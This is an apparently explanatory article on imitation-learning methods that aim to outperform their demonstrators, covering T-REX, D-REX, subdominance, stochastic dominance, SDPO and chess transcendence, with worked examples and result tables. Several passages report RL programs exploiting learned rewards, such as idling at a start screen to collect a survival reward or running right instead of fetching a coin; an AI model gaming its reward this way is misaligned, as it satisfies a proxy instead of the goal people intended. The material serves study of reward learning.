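Simulators in which a program lands a spacecraft or makes a robot run also score each attempt. Researchers can hide this score from the program during training, then use it to check whether the program improved on its demonstrators. In the cursor and fairness experiments, researchers had no such independent check, because they judged success by the same features they trained on.

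The score for an attempt is its *return*, the sum of the *rewards* for each step, and higher is better. Programs usually learn these tasks by *reinforcement learning*, which means trying many actions and repeating those that lead to more reward. When the true reward is hidden, a program can instead learn a reward from a ranking of the demonstrations, or it can be trained to dominate the demonstrations directly.

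### Learning a reward from rankings

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a ranking method. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, even if all of them are poor, whereas most earlier methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal.

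Someone first ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. A neural network then gives a reward to every situation in them, and R is the total for one demonstration. Training adjusts the network to make the observed ranking as probable as possible under the formula

P(j ranks above i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)).

If the totals are 3 and 1, for example, the demonstration with 3 has an 88% chance of ranking higher. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX cuts them into thousands of short portions and gives each portion the rank of the demonstration it came from. Finally, a reinforcement-learning program trains to maximize the learned reward.

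In the example of five demonstrations, with time and error as costs, a ranking can reveal roughly how the person ranking them weighs the two costs. Suppose this person gives time a weight of w and error a weight of 1 − w. They prefer B (3, 3) to A (2, 6) only if w is below 3/4, and B to C (6, 2) only if w is above 1/4. Comparing any of these three with D (8, 8) or E (9, 9) adds nothing about w, because A, B and C all have lower time and error than D and E.

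If the program is told only that B is the best, it might choose w = 3/4 when the true value is just above 1/4. On the curve time × error = 6.25, it would then perform at about (1.4, 4.3), where this person's cost is 3.6, compared with 3 for B. If the program is also told that the person prefers A to C, w must be between 1/2 and 3/4. Any choice in that range gives a cost of at most 2.9, so the program is certain to beat the best demonstration.

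In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, giving it 12 demonstrations of each game by partly trained programs. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, for example, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. The exception was the maze game Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0.

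They also tried recordings of novice human players in five games, ranking the recordings by their true scores. T-REX beat the best novice recording at Q*bert (6,869 to 875), Space Invaders (1,092 to 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 to 4,210). It lost at Montezuma's Revenge (0 to 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 to 1,360). Both of these games, like Hero, require a player to find a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

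Rankings by people were less accurate. Online workers who compared pairs of videos from the original eight games picked the better one 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games with their rankings. It scored almost nothing in the racing game Enduro, where the workers were least accurate.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the method performs, because each comes from the best of three training runs, chosen by the true score. Someone using T-REX on a task without a score could not choose the best run this way.

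### When extrapolation works

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives a condition that guarantees a program will beat its demonstrators' average. A slightly simpler version applies when reinforcement learning finds the best behaviour for the learned reward. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, and d the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The errors over a whole attempt then add up to at most e/(1 − d).

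The learned reward can underrate the optimal behaviour by that amount and overrate the program's behaviour by the same amount. The program's true return is therefore at most 2e/(1 − d) below the optimum. It must beat the demonstrators' average if

optimal return − demonstrators' average return > 2e / (1 − d).

Using the best return instead of the average gives a condition that guarantees the program beats the best demonstration. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, d is 0.99, the optimal return is 100 and the best demonstration's return is 90. The program is certain to beat it if e is below 0.05. If the best demonstration's return is only 50, e can be up to 0.25. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, which helps explain the large improvements in Breakout and similar games.

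Measuring e is difficult because it covers every situation, including those that no demonstration reached. A ranking tests the learned reward only on the demonstrations, but a program that surpasses them will often enter new situations. Without the true reward, nobody can measure the error in those situations.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that such methods tend to fail in this way. A program that optimises a mistaken reward moves into situations outside the training data, where it collects a high learned reward but a low true one. Irrelevant features that happen to accompany success, errors in the preferences and incomplete observations all made this worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin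 is always on the right. Programs trained on it can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, and the two goals produce the same behaviour until someone moves the coin.

T-REX had similar problems. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side won or lost by much. With Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the learned reward was only weakly related to the true one, and the robot travelled 7 units compared with the best demonstration's 55. A high score doesn't prove that the program learned the right reward. In Q*bert, the learned reward was also a poor guide to the true score, yet T-REX scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800. It had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had done.

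### Making the rankings automatically

Ranking demonstrations takes work, and many existing recordings have no ranking. The second 2019 paper introduces D-REX, a method that produces a ranking automatically. D-REX trains a program to copy the demonstrators' actions, then makes it perform worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the Atari tests, the share of random actions ranged from 2% to 100%. D-REX ranks attempts with fewer random actions above those with more, then applies T-REX to this ranking.

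The method assumes that the copied behaviour is better than random and gets worse as randomness increases, which was nearly always true in the tests. But ranking behaviour by how random it is can't reveal a mistake that every demonstrator makes. If they all drift to the left, the copy does too, and random actions make the drift less regular. The program may then learn from the ranking that drifting left is good.

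D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks (two with simulated robots and seven Atari games). To check that it had learned more than the value of staying alive, Brown and colleagues also trained a program that received one point for every step.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
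| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In every game except Pong, D-REX did better than the program rewarded only for surviving, so D-REX had usually learned more than how to survive. But the survival program also beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games. In those games, beating the best demonstration is weak evidence that a program has learned what the demonstrators were trying to do.

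The reward function D-REX learned often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the program sometimes sat at the start screen indefinitely, collecting it. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them last.

### Satisficing and aspiration levels

T-REX and D-REX assume that a single reward applies to all the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues drop this assumption and start from Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing* (1956), which holds that people facing a hard decision look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. A novice might be content with a slow, jerky landing as long as the spacecraft doesn't crash, while an expert might expect a smooth one.

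An *aspiration level* is the standard that a performance has to meet. It consists of a set of cost weights w, a threshold ν (the Greek letter nu) and the part of the performance that it covers. A performance ξ meets the aspiration if

cost(ξ) < ν,

where the cost uses the weights w. A demonstrator may have several aspirations at once, and a performance is acceptable to that person if it meets all of them.

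The program doesn't know any of these weights or thresholds, but it can still guarantee acceptability by dominating the demonstration ξ̃, because it then costs no more whatever the weights are. If the demonstrator found ξ̃ acceptable, then

cost(ξ) ≤ cost(ξ̃) < ν

for each aspiration that covers the whole performance, so ξ is acceptable too.

The guarantee depends on people being satisfied with what they did, which is doubtful for some recordings. The worst human lunar-lander attempt in the study had a return of −419, and its player probably didn't consider it good enough. Dominating that attempt shows only that the program did no worse.

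A performance can also be acceptable without dominating the demonstration. Suppose A's demonstrator, who performed at (2, 6), would accept any time below 3 and any error below 7. System T, at (2.5, 2.5), meets both standards although it is slower than A. If demonstrators were satisfied with their own performances, the share of them that a system satisfies is therefore at least as large as the share of demonstrations it dominates.

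### Training the behaviour directly

Shah and colleagues use subdominance (how far a behaviour falls short of dominating a demonstration by a margin) as the penalty in reinforcement learning, whereas the cursor program learned cost weights first.

The program attempts the task, and the algorithm calculates the attempt's subdominance against the demonstrations. The algorithm makes actions in attempts with low subdominance more likely and those in attempts with high subdominance less likely. This *policy-gradient* method needs a simulator but no formula for the task's dynamics. The algorithm can divide the subdominance among the steps of an attempt to show which actions contributed to it, although assigning it all to the last step worked equally well in practice.

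An offline version needs no simulator. It scores each recorded demonstration by its subdominance against the others and learns mainly from the better ones. Shah and colleagues used it to give the online version a reasonable starting point.

They also developed a version that compares parts of attempts. Suppose that D, at (8, 8), consists of an excellent first half at (1, 1) and a terrible second half at (7, 7). System S scores (2, 2) on each half, or (4, 4) in total, so it comfortably dominates D and learns nothing from it. Comparing the first halves separately shows that D was better in that part.

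To make such comparisons fair, the program starts from a random moment in a demonstration and continues for 10% to 25% of the maximum length of an attempt. The algorithm divides this continuation and the demonstrator's own into portions. It pairs each of the demonstrator's portions with the program's portion that comes closest to matching it, then trains on the pair in which the program falls furthest short. This requires a simulator that can restart from any recorded moment, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

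### Results on synthetic and human demonstrations

The experiments used five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, landing a spacecraft, and moving three robots (a one-legged hopper, a running "half-cheetah" and a two-legged walker). A partly trained program supplied 100 demonstrations of each task. Non-experts also played the lunar lander with an Xbox controller. The table compares the online version with the mean of the demonstrations kept back for testing and with the best demonstration in the whole set.

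| Task | Mean of held-out demonstrations | Best demonstration | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 116 | 194 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,470 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 303 | 193 |

The online method beat the mean in every task, but it beat the best demonstration in only two. A version of T-REX with the same cost features also beat the best demonstration in those two tasks, and its return of 2,657 on the hopper was the highest of any method. When Shah and colleagues removed the best demonstrations from the training data, their method generally held up better than T-REX, except on the half-cheetah.

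On the human data, the online method scored 193, well ahead of the other imitation methods, which all had negative average returns. The best human attempt scored 303, close to the maximum of about 310 that Shah and colleagues give for their version of the game, so there was almost no room to beat it.

The program's score of 193 exceeded the human mean of 173, but a few disastrous attempts probably pulled that mean down, since human returns ranged from −419 to 303. The typical human attempt may have scored more than 193. The program was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 5 compared with 118 for the human attempts. The result depended on the version of the method. The offline version averaged −25 on the human data, and the two versions that compared portions averaged 6 and −76.

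### Does acceptability track performance?

For the synthetic demonstrations, Shah and colleagues also report each method's relative acceptability rate. This is the rate at which the method's attempts dominated a held-out demonstration, divided by the rate at which a randomly chosen demonstration did.

The table shows which method did best on each measure. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a program to imitate the demonstrators so closely that a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from theirs. The learned-feature version of the subdominance method replaces the hand-picked cost features with three that a neural network learns from demonstrations labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

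| Task | Highest relative rate | Return of that method | Highest return | Relative rate of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 2.68 (portions) | 199 | 200 (three methods) | 2.04 to 2.62 |
| Lunar lander | 2.24 (learned features) | −269 | 268 (three methods) | 0.49 to 1.16 |
| Hopper | 6.40 (GAIL) | 601 | 2,657 (T-REX with cost features) | 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 3.99 (GAIL) | 1,595 | 1,626 (offline) | 1.93 |
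| Walker | 8.73 (copying actions) | 526 | 2,592 (learned features) | 1.86 |

In three of the five tasks, the method with the highest acceptability rate had a lower return than the average demonstration. Across all ten methods that Shah and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between acceptability and return is about 0.85 for the half-cheetah and 0.64 for the walker, but only about 0.25 for the lander, 0.18 for the cart and pole, and zero for the hopper. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the methods in the same order.

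The relative rates can also make dominance sound more common than it was. No method can dominate more than 100% of the demonstrations, so GAIL's relative rate of 6.40 on the hopper implies that a random demonstration dominated another at most 16% of the time. The online method, with a relative rate of 1.63, therefore dominated at most about 25% of the demonstrations. By the same calculation, every version of the subdominance method dominated at most about 25% of the demonstrations on the walker.

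### What the features leave out

The mismatch is clearest for the lander that had more than twice the demonstrations' acceptability rate but an average return of −269. The rate uses six features: the squares of the lander's horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, tilt and rate of turning, each summed over the flight. None of them measures whether it landed safely. A violent impact adds only a few steps of high speed, while a careful pilot who hovers before landing adds to the totals at every step. This may be how such a poor lander dominated so many demonstrations.

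Shah and colleagues illustrate a related problem using an imaginary task in which each step until success has a cost of 10. A demonstrator who succeeds after four steps has a cost of 40. A program that fails and stops after three steps has a cost of 30, so it dominates the successful demonstration. Their remedy is to add a fixed cost for every step missing from an attempt that ends early. They used it when training a program from random behaviour on a task with this problem.

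Something similar may have happened with the hopper. Its five features penalise low speed, low height, a poor torso angle and effort, and their costs are never negative, so a robot that hops well for longer accumulates more cost on every feature even though its return also rises. This fits the results for GAIL, which had a high acceptability rate and a low return, and for the T-REX version that had the highest return but dominated nothing. But falling early can't be enough by itself to make behaviour acceptable. A method related to GAIL had an average return of 11, so its hopper probably fell almost at once, yet its acceptability rate was 0.02. Wasteful movements before the fall could explain this.

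On the cart and pole, the return is an incomplete measure because it counts only how long the pole stays up. T-REX scored 199 out of 200 but almost never dominated a demonstration, because it moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators did. Someone who wanted the cart to stay near the middle could reasonably reject that performance.

A designer could prevent some of these mismatches by recording the outcome as a cost feature. If a crash counted as 1 and a safe landing as 0, no crashed flight could dominate a safe landing, however low its other costs. For the hopper, the designer could add a cost for each step by which an attempt fell short of full length. Shah and colleagues deliberately chose features that would not reveal the true score, which makes their experiment a harder test of learning. Outside an experiment, a designer who knows that crashing is bad has no reason to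 leave it out of the features.

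## Stochastic dominance: comparing a system's whole range of results with the human range

*First-order stochastic dominance* is a stricter standard than beating the human mean, which is often too easy, and a looser one than dominating every demonstration, which is often impossible. It compares the full distribution of a system's results with the full human distribution, so a system can meet it by varying its behaviour as people do.

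### Levels and pairs

Suppose that a task has one cost, for which lower is better, and that X is the system's cost on a random attempt and Y is the cost of a random human attempt. The system stochastically dominates the people if it has at least as high a chance as they do of reaching every level z:

P(X ≤ z) ≥ P(Y ≤ z) for every z.

As a function of z, each side of this formula is a *cumulative distribution*. For example, suppose the human costs are 2, 4 and 6 and the system's costs are 1, 3 and 5, with each value equally likely.

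| Chance of a cost no higher than | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| System | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The system's chance is never lower, so it stochastically dominates the people.

Sorting both lists and pairing the results in order gives the same answer. The system's 1 goes with the human 2, its 3 with the 4, and its 5 with the 6. Lower results are better, so the system does better in every pair. Whenever the condition on cumulative distributions holds for two lists of equal length, the system does at least as well in every pair. Suppose the third-best human result is h. At least three human results are then no higher than h, so the condition implies that at least three of the system's results are also no higher than h, and its third-best result is at least as good as the human one. The same reasoning applies to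 every other position.

Stochastic dominance can also be described in terms of preferences. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) cites a 1969 theorem by Hadar and Russell. By this theorem, stated for costs, one distribution stochastically dominates another exactly when everyone who never prefers a higher cost is at least as satisfied with the first on average. If the system dominates, its results can be paired with human results so that the system's is at least as good in every pair. Its average value is then at least as high, however much a person cares about each extra unit of cost. Conversely, if the system is less likely than humans to keep the cost within some limit, a person who cares only about meeting that limit will prefer the humans.

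### Between the mean and every demonstration

The next table compares four systems with the human costs of 2, 4 and 6, which have a mean of 4. A random pairing takes one system result and one human result independently, so there are nine possible pairings.

| System's costs | Mean | Random pairings won | Stochastically dominates people | Always beats every human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 6 of 9 | yes | no |
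| 1, 1, 7 | 3 | 6 of 9 | no | no |
| Always 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 of 9 | no | no |
| Always 1.5 | 1.5 | 9 of 9 | yes | yes |

The first three systems all beat the human mean and win the same share of random pairings, but only the first stochastically dominates the people. The second has a result of 7, which is worse than anything the people did, so someone who can't tolerate a result above 6 should prefer the people. The third is consistent and has a lower mean than the first, but it never reaches 2, which the people do a third of the time. Someone who needs a result of 2 or less, such as a runner trying to beat a qualifying time, should also prefer the people.

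The first system beats all three human results only when it scores 1, which happens a third of the time, so it falls well short of dominating each demonstration. A system that always beats every human result must stochastically dominate the humans, and one that stochastically dominates them must have a mean score at least as good as theirs, but neither implication holds in reverse.

A program that can do whatever the demonstrators did can always achieve stochastic dominance, though it may not be able to dominate every demonstration. If it copies demonstrations chosen at random, its results have the same distribution as the human results, which meets the standard. It still meets the standard if it improves one of the copied performances and leaves the others unchanged.

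Stochastic dominance can't rank every pair of systems, however. Neither the people nor the system with costs of 1, 1 and 7 dominates the other, because the system is more likely to reach 1 and the people are more likely to stay below 7. *Beyond Expectations* gives this as one reason why machine learning has rarely used stochastic dominance. The other is that the condition is hard to check computationally, because it has to hold at infinitely many levels. This requirement also means that one exceptional human success or one disastrous result from the system is enough to prevent dominance.

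### Several priorities, several styles

In their 2025 paper on imitation, Farajzadeh and colleagues use stochastic dominance to deal with demonstrators who want different things. Their method, *pluralistic stochastic dominance*, uses a range of possible reward functions and, for each one, compares the distribution of the imitator's rewards with the distribution of the demonstrations' rewards.

The earlier example has five demonstrations, with times and errors of A (2, 6), B (3, 3), C (6, 2), D (8, 8) and E (9, 9). Each set of weights on time and error gives a different reward function. Suppose again that the best attainable performances satisfy time × error = 6.25. System T, which always performs at (2.5, 2.5), dominates B, D and E, and no point on this curve dominates more than three demonstrations.

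T does not stochastically dominate the demonstrations for every set of weights. If only time matters, T never matches the one demonstration in five that has a time of 2. If only error matters, it never matches C's error of 2. To meet the standard in both cases, a system must have a time of 2 or less on at least a fifth of its attempts and an error of 2 or less on at least a fifth. On the curve, a performance with a time of 2 has an error of 3.125, so no single performance counts towards both requirements, and the system needs at least one fast style and one accurate style.

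A system meets the standard if it performs at (2, 3.125) a fifth of the time, at (3.125, 2) a fifth of the time and at (2.5, 2.5) the rest of the time. We can pair its fast performance with A, its accurate one with C, and its three balanced ones with B, D and E. In each pair, the system is at least as good on both features, so it stochastically dominates the demonstrations for every set of non-negative weights. Its average equal-weight total is 5.05, slightly worse than T's 5.

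This variety comes from the conflict between speed and accuracy. If a system could reach (2, 2), it could perform there every time and dominate all five demonstrations with only one style. The system above has no slow, inaccurate style corresponding to D and E, because its balanced performance is better than both for everyone.

### Optimal transport

Training such a system requires finding the pairs, which can be done by sorting when there is only one measure. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues use this in *Alignment via Optimal Transport* to train a language model so that the rewards of the answers people preferred stochastically dominate the rewards of the answers people rejected. With several measures there is no natural order to sort by, since A comes first on time but C comes first on error.

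*Optimal transport* is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the lowest total penalty. When both distributions are lists of equal length, this means pairing their members so that the total penalty is as low as possible. Farajzadeh and colleagues use it to match the imitator's performances with the demonstrations, then define the training objective over the matched pairs.

Suppose the penalty for a pair is the amount by which the system is worse on each feature, summed over the two features. This is subdominance with a margin of zero. The penalties against the three better demonstrations are as follows.

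| System's performance | A (2, 6) | B (3, 3) | C (6, 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3.125) | 0 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.42 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| (3.125, 2) | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.42 |

If a learner compares every attempt with every demonstration, its average penalty is lowest when all its attempts are at (2.5, 2.5), so training moves them there. The earlier subdominance methods compare attempts this way, so they tend to lose any style that suits only A or only C.

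Matched pairs have the opposite effect. If a system makes three attempts at (2.5, 2.5), one must be paired with A and another with C, for a total penalty of 1. The learner can reduce this total by making the attempt paired with A faster and the attempt paired with C more accurate. When these attempts reach (2, 3.125) and (3.125, 2), the total is zero. The learner no longer has to compromise between demonstrations, because each attempt has to be good enough only for the one it is paired with.

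The same mathematics can test a finished system. In *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues use it to compare AI models on several measures at once. They say researchers have studied the case of several measures much less than the case of one.

### Improving a program for people who disagree

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from demonstrations to rankings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a program's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. Many such methods assume everyone has the same preferences and that rankings differ only because of noise. When preferences really differ, the majority's preferences can override everyone else's.

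The new method, SDPO, starts with an existing policy and looks for one that stochastically dominates it for every user. The paper defines this as having at least as high an expected reward under every reward function consistent with that user's ranking. A ranking shows which output a user prefers but not by how much, so the guarantee has to hold for any size of difference.

If every user ranks one output at least as high as another, moving probability from the worse output to the better one can't harm anybody. Suppose a program produces outputs P, Q, R and S, each 25% of the time. One user ranks them P, Q, R, S, and another ranks them Q, R, P, S. Both put S last, so its probability can safely move to any of the others. Both prefer Q to R, so R's probability can safely move to Q. They disagree about P and Q, so moving probability between those two would harm one user.

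SDPO goes through the users in random order. For each user, it takes probability from the outputs that everyone considers worse than that user's favourite and gives it to the favourite. If the first user goes first, SDPO moves the 25% from S to P, then the 25% from R to Q, so the program produces P and Q half the time each. If the second user goes first, SDPO moves the probability of both R and S to Q, leaving P at 25% and Q at 75%. Either result is at least as good as the original for both users, but the order affects who gains more. SDPO then trains the program towards the new probabilities.

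Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on Point Bot, a simulated robot that has to cross a flat space to reach a goal. Two rankers both favoured short paths, but one was indifferent to certain grey regions while the other avoided them. The starting policy was cloned from demonstrations that reflected both preferences.

They compared SDPO with two other methods. Self-play preference optimisation trains a policy by comparing its attempts with one another. The reward-model baseline trains on a weighted combination of the two rankers' true rewards, which a real developer would not know. The table gives the change in average reward relative to the starting policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward. It also gives the results of two comparisons between the new policy's attempts and the starting policy's.

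| Measure | Ranker | Reward model | Self-play | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | 1 | 0.843 | 1.800 | 0.620 |
| Change in reward | 2 | −0.404 | −0.223 | 0.438 |
| Change in reward | Equal mixture | 0.549 | 1.772 | 1.090 |
| Share of attempts that can be paired one-to-one with a worse starting attempt | 1 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Same share | 2 | 36.4% | 41.0% | 98.8% |
| Share of random pairings won | 1 | 78.7% | 96.6% | 69.2% |
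| Same share | 2 | 36.2% | 40.8% | 72.1% |

Only SDPO improved the results for both rankers. Self-play improved the first ranker's results much more than SDPO did, but worsened the second's. Self-play also had the highest reward under an equal mixture of the two rankers' preferences, so someone who cared only about the total could reasonably choose it. The mixture's figures are not averages of the two above them because the mixture has its own standard deviation. SDPO guarantees that a measure of social welfare won't fall, provided the measure never falls when a user gains, but it does not guarantee the largest increase.

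The reward-model policy's paths always followed the same style. Self-play kept both styles but rarely avoided the grey regions. SDPO produced both styles and a range of compromises between them.

The one-to-one figures need a baseline, because even two random samples from the same policy would not pair perfectly. If we draw two samples of 100 attempts from the same policy and ignore ties, we can on average make about 92 pairs in which the second sample's attempt is better. SDPO's 98.8% and 100% are above this baseline. The reward-model policy's 79.0% for the first ranker is below it, because part of the reward distribution got worse even though that ranker's average reward rose by 0.843 standard deviations.

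This is a small test, with two rankers defined by known reward functions, one simple task and no reported uncertainty. The reward-model baseline is also weaker than it should be. It trained on the true rewards but did worse than self-play for both rankers, so the problem may be how it was trained rather than its objective. The most important limitation for any claim about human performance is that the test compares SDPO with its own starting policy. That policy imperfectly copies the demonstrations, so SDPO could improve on it for every ranker and still do worse than the demonstrators.

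Adding users would also make improvement harder. Two unrelated rankings agree on about half of all pairs of outputs. Ten unrelated rankings all agree on only about one pair in 512, which leaves very few changes that SDPO can make. Real users agree more than this, since almost everyone dislikes a robot that never reaches the goal. But once a program stops producing outputs that everyone dislikes, a single user with unusual tastes can block most further changes.

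### Inferring rewards from whole distributions

Wu and colleagues use stochastic dominance to infer what an expert values, not to surpass them. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the same action in the same situation always brings the same reward, and they match only average returns. Wu and colleagues treat the reward as random. For example, a robot that handles fragile objects may get different results from identical movements, and the dopamine signals that seem to guide an animal's behaviour vary from trial to trial. A reward that is always 50 has the same average as one that is equally likely to be 0 or 100, so matching averages can't separate the two.

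Their method alternates between two steps. In the first, it looks for a distribution of rewards under which the expert's returns stochastically dominate the learner's. It does this by sorting both sets of returns and reducing the average amount by which the learner is ahead. If the learner's returns are 1, 3 and 5 and the expert's are 2, 2 and 6, the expert has the higher mean, but the learner is ahead by 1 in the middle pair. The average violation is therefore 1/3, and the method adjusts the rewards to reduce it. (In the 2025 text, the version of this formula that uses cumulative distributions has the learner and the expert the wrong way round.)

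In the second step, the learner tries to increase its returns under the new rewards. Wu and colleagues can't optimise the violation directly here, so they use a risk measure instead, such as the average of the worst outcomes. This lets the learner reproduce both an expert's average return and the expert's caution.

Here the expert should dominate, so the dominance runs in the opposite direction from a claim of superhuman performance. When training succeeds, the two distributions match. Wu and colleagues report state-of-the-art imitation on simulated robots and also apply the method to recordings of animal behaviour. The 2026 conference version adds a proof that the algorithm converges in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the desired accuracy.

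### Frequent losses to individuals

A system can stochastically dominate people and still lose to them often. Suppose that 100 people have scores of 2, 4, 6, ..., 200, where lower is better, and that the system's scores are 1, 3, 5, ..., 199. The system dominates, but it wins only 50.5% of random pairings. If there are no ties, a system that stochastically dominates people wins at least half of such pairings, but it need not win many more.

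A system whose cost distribution dominates the human one can still do worse than people on almost every task when both do the same tasks. Suppose that the 100 human costs come from 100 different tasks. The system might have a cost of 3 on the task where people have 2, a cost of 5 where they have 4, and so on up to 199 where they have 198, but a cost of 1 where they have 200. Its distribution then dominates theirs, although it does worse on 99 of the 100 tasks. A comparison of distributions doesn't show which results belong to the same task, so a tester who has task-by-task results should report those as well.

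Stochastic dominance is the right standard when the alternative to the system is a random draw from the human distribution, but it is too weak when people can choose who does the job. In the first example, suppose that the human costs of 2, 4 and 6 belong to three surgeons, each of whom always performs at the same level. The system, with costs of 1, 3 and 5, does worse than the best surgeon two-thirds of the time, and its average of 3 is worse than that surgeon's 2. A patient who can choose the best surgeon should do so, but a patient who would otherwise get one of the three at random should choose the system, whether the patient wants the best average, fears a disaster or hopes for an exceptional result.

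The same problem affects a system with several styles. The system that performs at (2, 3.125) on a fifth of its attempts is as fast as A on those attempts. If A's demonstrator cares only about time, their own performance is better than the system's on the other four-fifths. SDPO's users are in a similar position. The new policy raised both rankers' average rewards, but a random attempt by the old policy was still at least as good as one by the new policy about three times in ten.

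If the system knew that A's demonstrator was in a hurry, it could use its fast style every time and match A on speed. To do that, it would have to learn something about each person's priorities, for example by letting people choose a style. Without that information, a varied system can offer each style as often as people do, but it can't make sure that each style reaches the people who want it.

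## Chess: a model stronger than every player it learned from

A program that copies randomly chosen human performances gets the same range of results as the people it copies. In chess, a small change to such a program can make it stronger than every player it learned from. It still learns how often people play each move, but then plays only the most popular one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect, worked out some of the conditions for it, and tested it on models trained only on weak players' games.

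### Beating the best single expert

Zhang and colleagues call everyone who supplies training data an *expert*, however weak. A model *transcends* its experts if its expected score is higher than that of the best of them:

R(model) > max over i of R(expert i).

R is the average reward over a test distribution, which is a chosen mix of situations such as chess positions. A higher R is better, and everyone is scored with the same reward function.

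The definition compares averages, so the model does not have to beat any expert's best performance, which would be a much higher standard. In the earlier example, one expert gave demonstrations A, B and C, and two beginners gave D and E. System T transcends all three people because it beats each person's average, although it dominates only 60% of the demonstrations. Similarly, a chess model can have better average results than every player in its data, even if some of those players have had games better than any of its own.

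### Why copying alone is not enough

With unlimited data, a model trained to predict the next move learns the average of the players' probabilities. If three players find the best move 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and each supplies a third of the data, the model finds it 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that pure imitation never outperforms the best expert when every expert is equally represented in every situation, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

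The model needs a lower *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly it favours likely choices. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ (tau) is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. At τ = 1 it plays them in those proportions. It plays the favourite two-thirds of the time at τ = 0.5 and 99.8% of the time at τ = 0.1. The paper's proofs use a slightly different formula, but with either one the probability of playing the favourite approaches 100% as τ approaches zero.

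The model's most probable move is the one that would win a vote among the players. Suppose two players each find the right move 45% of the time, and otherwise one makes a mistake on the left of the board and the other makes a mistake on the right. Each player is usually wrong, but their average gives the right move 45% and each mistake 27.5%, so the vote picks the right move every time.

### Independent and shared mistakes

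Suppose three players each choose correctly between two moves with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for majority voting. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as more are added. With 25 such players, it is about 98%.

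The gain disappears if the players make the same mistakes. In all three rows below, each player is right 70% of the time.

| How the players go wrong | One player | Vote of three | Vote of a very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, in any position | 70% | 78.4% | almost 100% |
| All together, in the same 30% of positions | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Rarely in easy positions, usually in hard ones | 70% | 72.4% | 60% |

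In the last row, 60% of the positions are easy, and each player gets these right 90% of the time. The other 40% contain a trap, and each player avoids it only 40% of the time. A large crowd gets every easy position right and falls into every trap, so it does worse than a single player. Lowering the temperature would therefore make a model of these players weaker than the players.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) found a similar difference in small language models trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, a model favoured the correct solution in a pair 74.5% of the time. When the errors followed one consistent rule, it did so 47.2% of the time, which is about chance.

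### What the theorem requires

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that a model transcends at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always playing its most probable move beats the best expert. They prove that this condition holds in two cases.

A model can outperform a single expert who knows the best move but sometimes picks at random instead. Even a player who picks at random 90% of the time among ten moves plays the best one 19% of the time and each of the others 9%, so the model can recover perfect play by choosing the most frequent move. The model therefore doesn't need to learn from many players, as long as one player's errors are spread evenly enough across the other moves. Real players' errors are much less evenly spread, because players are more likely to make a tempting but bad capture than a pointless pawn move.

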